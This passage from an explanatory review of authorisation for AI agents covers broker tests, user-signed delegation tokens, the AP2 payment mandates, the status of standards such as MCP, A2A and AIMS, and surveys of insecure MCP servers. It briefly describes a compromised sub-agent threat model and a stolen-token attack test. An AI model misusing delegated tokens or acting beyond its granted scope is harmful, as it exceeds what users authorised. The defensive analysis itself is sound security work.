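In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 without it. These figures follow from the setup, because the broker permits only the delegated actions while the other runtime permits everything. More usefully, adding tools to the company's systems doesn't increase what a compromised sub-agent can do with its existing token.

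The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery result adds little evidence of security, because random forgeries have practically no chance against HMAC. In a more informative test, an attacker presented a stolen token along with the victim's program identity. The attack succeeded, as the researchers expected, which shows that binding a token to an identity helps only if the identity is hard to steal.

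On a laptop, the broker took about 2.6 microseconds to check a call and about 5.4 to issue a token. These times exclude the network round trip, which is the main delay that token exchange adds.

### Delegations signed by the user

In both designs so far, a login server signs the first token after the user approves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes adding a statement signed by the user. It builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "log in with" buttons, in which a provider confirms a user's identity to other services. The proposal uses three tokens:

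- **User's ID token:** the provider signs this at login, as it does today.
- **Agent-ID token:** this identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, limits and links to other systems.
- **Delegation token:** the user signs this to authorise the agent. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the scope and conditions such as an expiry or an address for checking revocation.

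A service checks that the three tokens belong together, so an attacker can't attach one user's delegation to a different agent. Because the user signs the delegation, a dishonest provider can't invent one in the user's name unless it also controls the user's key. Requiring this signature is difficult in practice, because people who log in through a provider don't normally have a key for signing documents. The three tokens cover the step from a user to an agent, and a chain would need more signed steps.

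South and colleagues also consider using verifiable credentials instead. These let a user reveal only the facts a service needs and don't require one provider to take part in every check. OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens. The researchers favour combining the two by putting a credential with further details inside an ordinary Agent-ID token. The paper sets out a framework but doesn't test it.

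Signed delegation suits payments because a merchant may later have to show that the customer agreed. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension for A2A and MCP that records consent in signed mandates. If a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $200, that instruction becomes an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds suitable tickets, the user approves that exact purchase by signing a Cart Mandate.

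For a task approved in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The Intent Mandate then works much like a capability token, and somebody has to check the purchase against it. The agent's Cart Mandate doesn't show that the user saw the tickets. If the instruction didn't mention a view of the stage, a pair of seats behind a pillar for $200 would still meet the conditions.

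AP2 records what the user wanted, while other measures protect the payment request. South recommends that any agent making high-value transfers use FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking and similar services. FAPI requires tokens bound to their holders.

### What has been adopted

As of December 2026, the finished standards mostly favour central servers, and the work specific to agents is at earlier stages.

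| Work | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard, 2020 | Server-issued tokens that can record user and actor |
| MCP authorisation | The project's own published specification, revised July 2026 | Access by an agent's software to one MCP server |
| A2A | The project's own published specification | Messages between agents, with authorisation left to other protocols |
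| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF working-group draft | Existing identity and OAuth standards applied to agents |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Individual draft, November 2026 | Agents acting on their own behalf |
| Niyikiza's attenuating tokens | Individual draft | Chains narrowed by holders |
| NIST's posts on agent identity | Blog posts, August and October 2026 | General advice |

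MCP bases its authorisation rules on OAuth 2.1. Dantuluri and Sundi explain that each token must name the server it is for, so a dishonest server can't reuse it at another. The rules don't cover chains of agents. A2A covers even less. Otsuka and colleagues found that it uses signatures to protect integrity but relies on other protocols for identity and authorisation decisions.

Kasselman and colleagues set out the AIMS model in an individual draft, which WIMSE, the IETF's group on workload identity, has since adopted as a working-group draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text but doesn't imply approval. AIMS defines no new protocol. It gives each agent one identifier, such as a SPIFFE name, and uses OAuth for permissions. The AI model must never have access to credentials. A user's click on "approve" in a chat window doesn't authorise anything by itself, and the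 agent still has to get a grant from the authorisation server.

AIMS also includes a way to sign web requests that covers a hash of the body. This would protect the arguments of MCP calls, which DPoP leaves unsigned. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group discussed a similar proposal in September, but warns that discussion doesn't make a proposal a standard.

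*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) addresses outside services that can require an administrator to register each new agent before it can get a token. In this draft, the service's administrator decides once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a grant that names one agent, and the service's authorisation server exchanges the grant for a token according to its own policy. The draft doesn't cover agents acting for a user, so it doesn't provide delegation chains, though it is meant to work with them. Carleton and colleagues call the draft exploratory and say it doesn't represent the plans of their employers, which include Anthropic and OpenAI.

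NIST's role has so far been advisory. In February, Booth and colleagues were still asking how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. In August, NIST's post *Back to the Future* drew on the responses and advised companies to give agents their own identities and short-lived, narrow credentials, using standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. It describes personal agents as a harder case, because a shop or a bank doesn't control them and may be unable to tell an agent from its user. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST plans formal publications from the project.

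Everyday practice is well behind these documents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Some of those may not need it because they provide only public information, such as weather forecasts. But the study also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.
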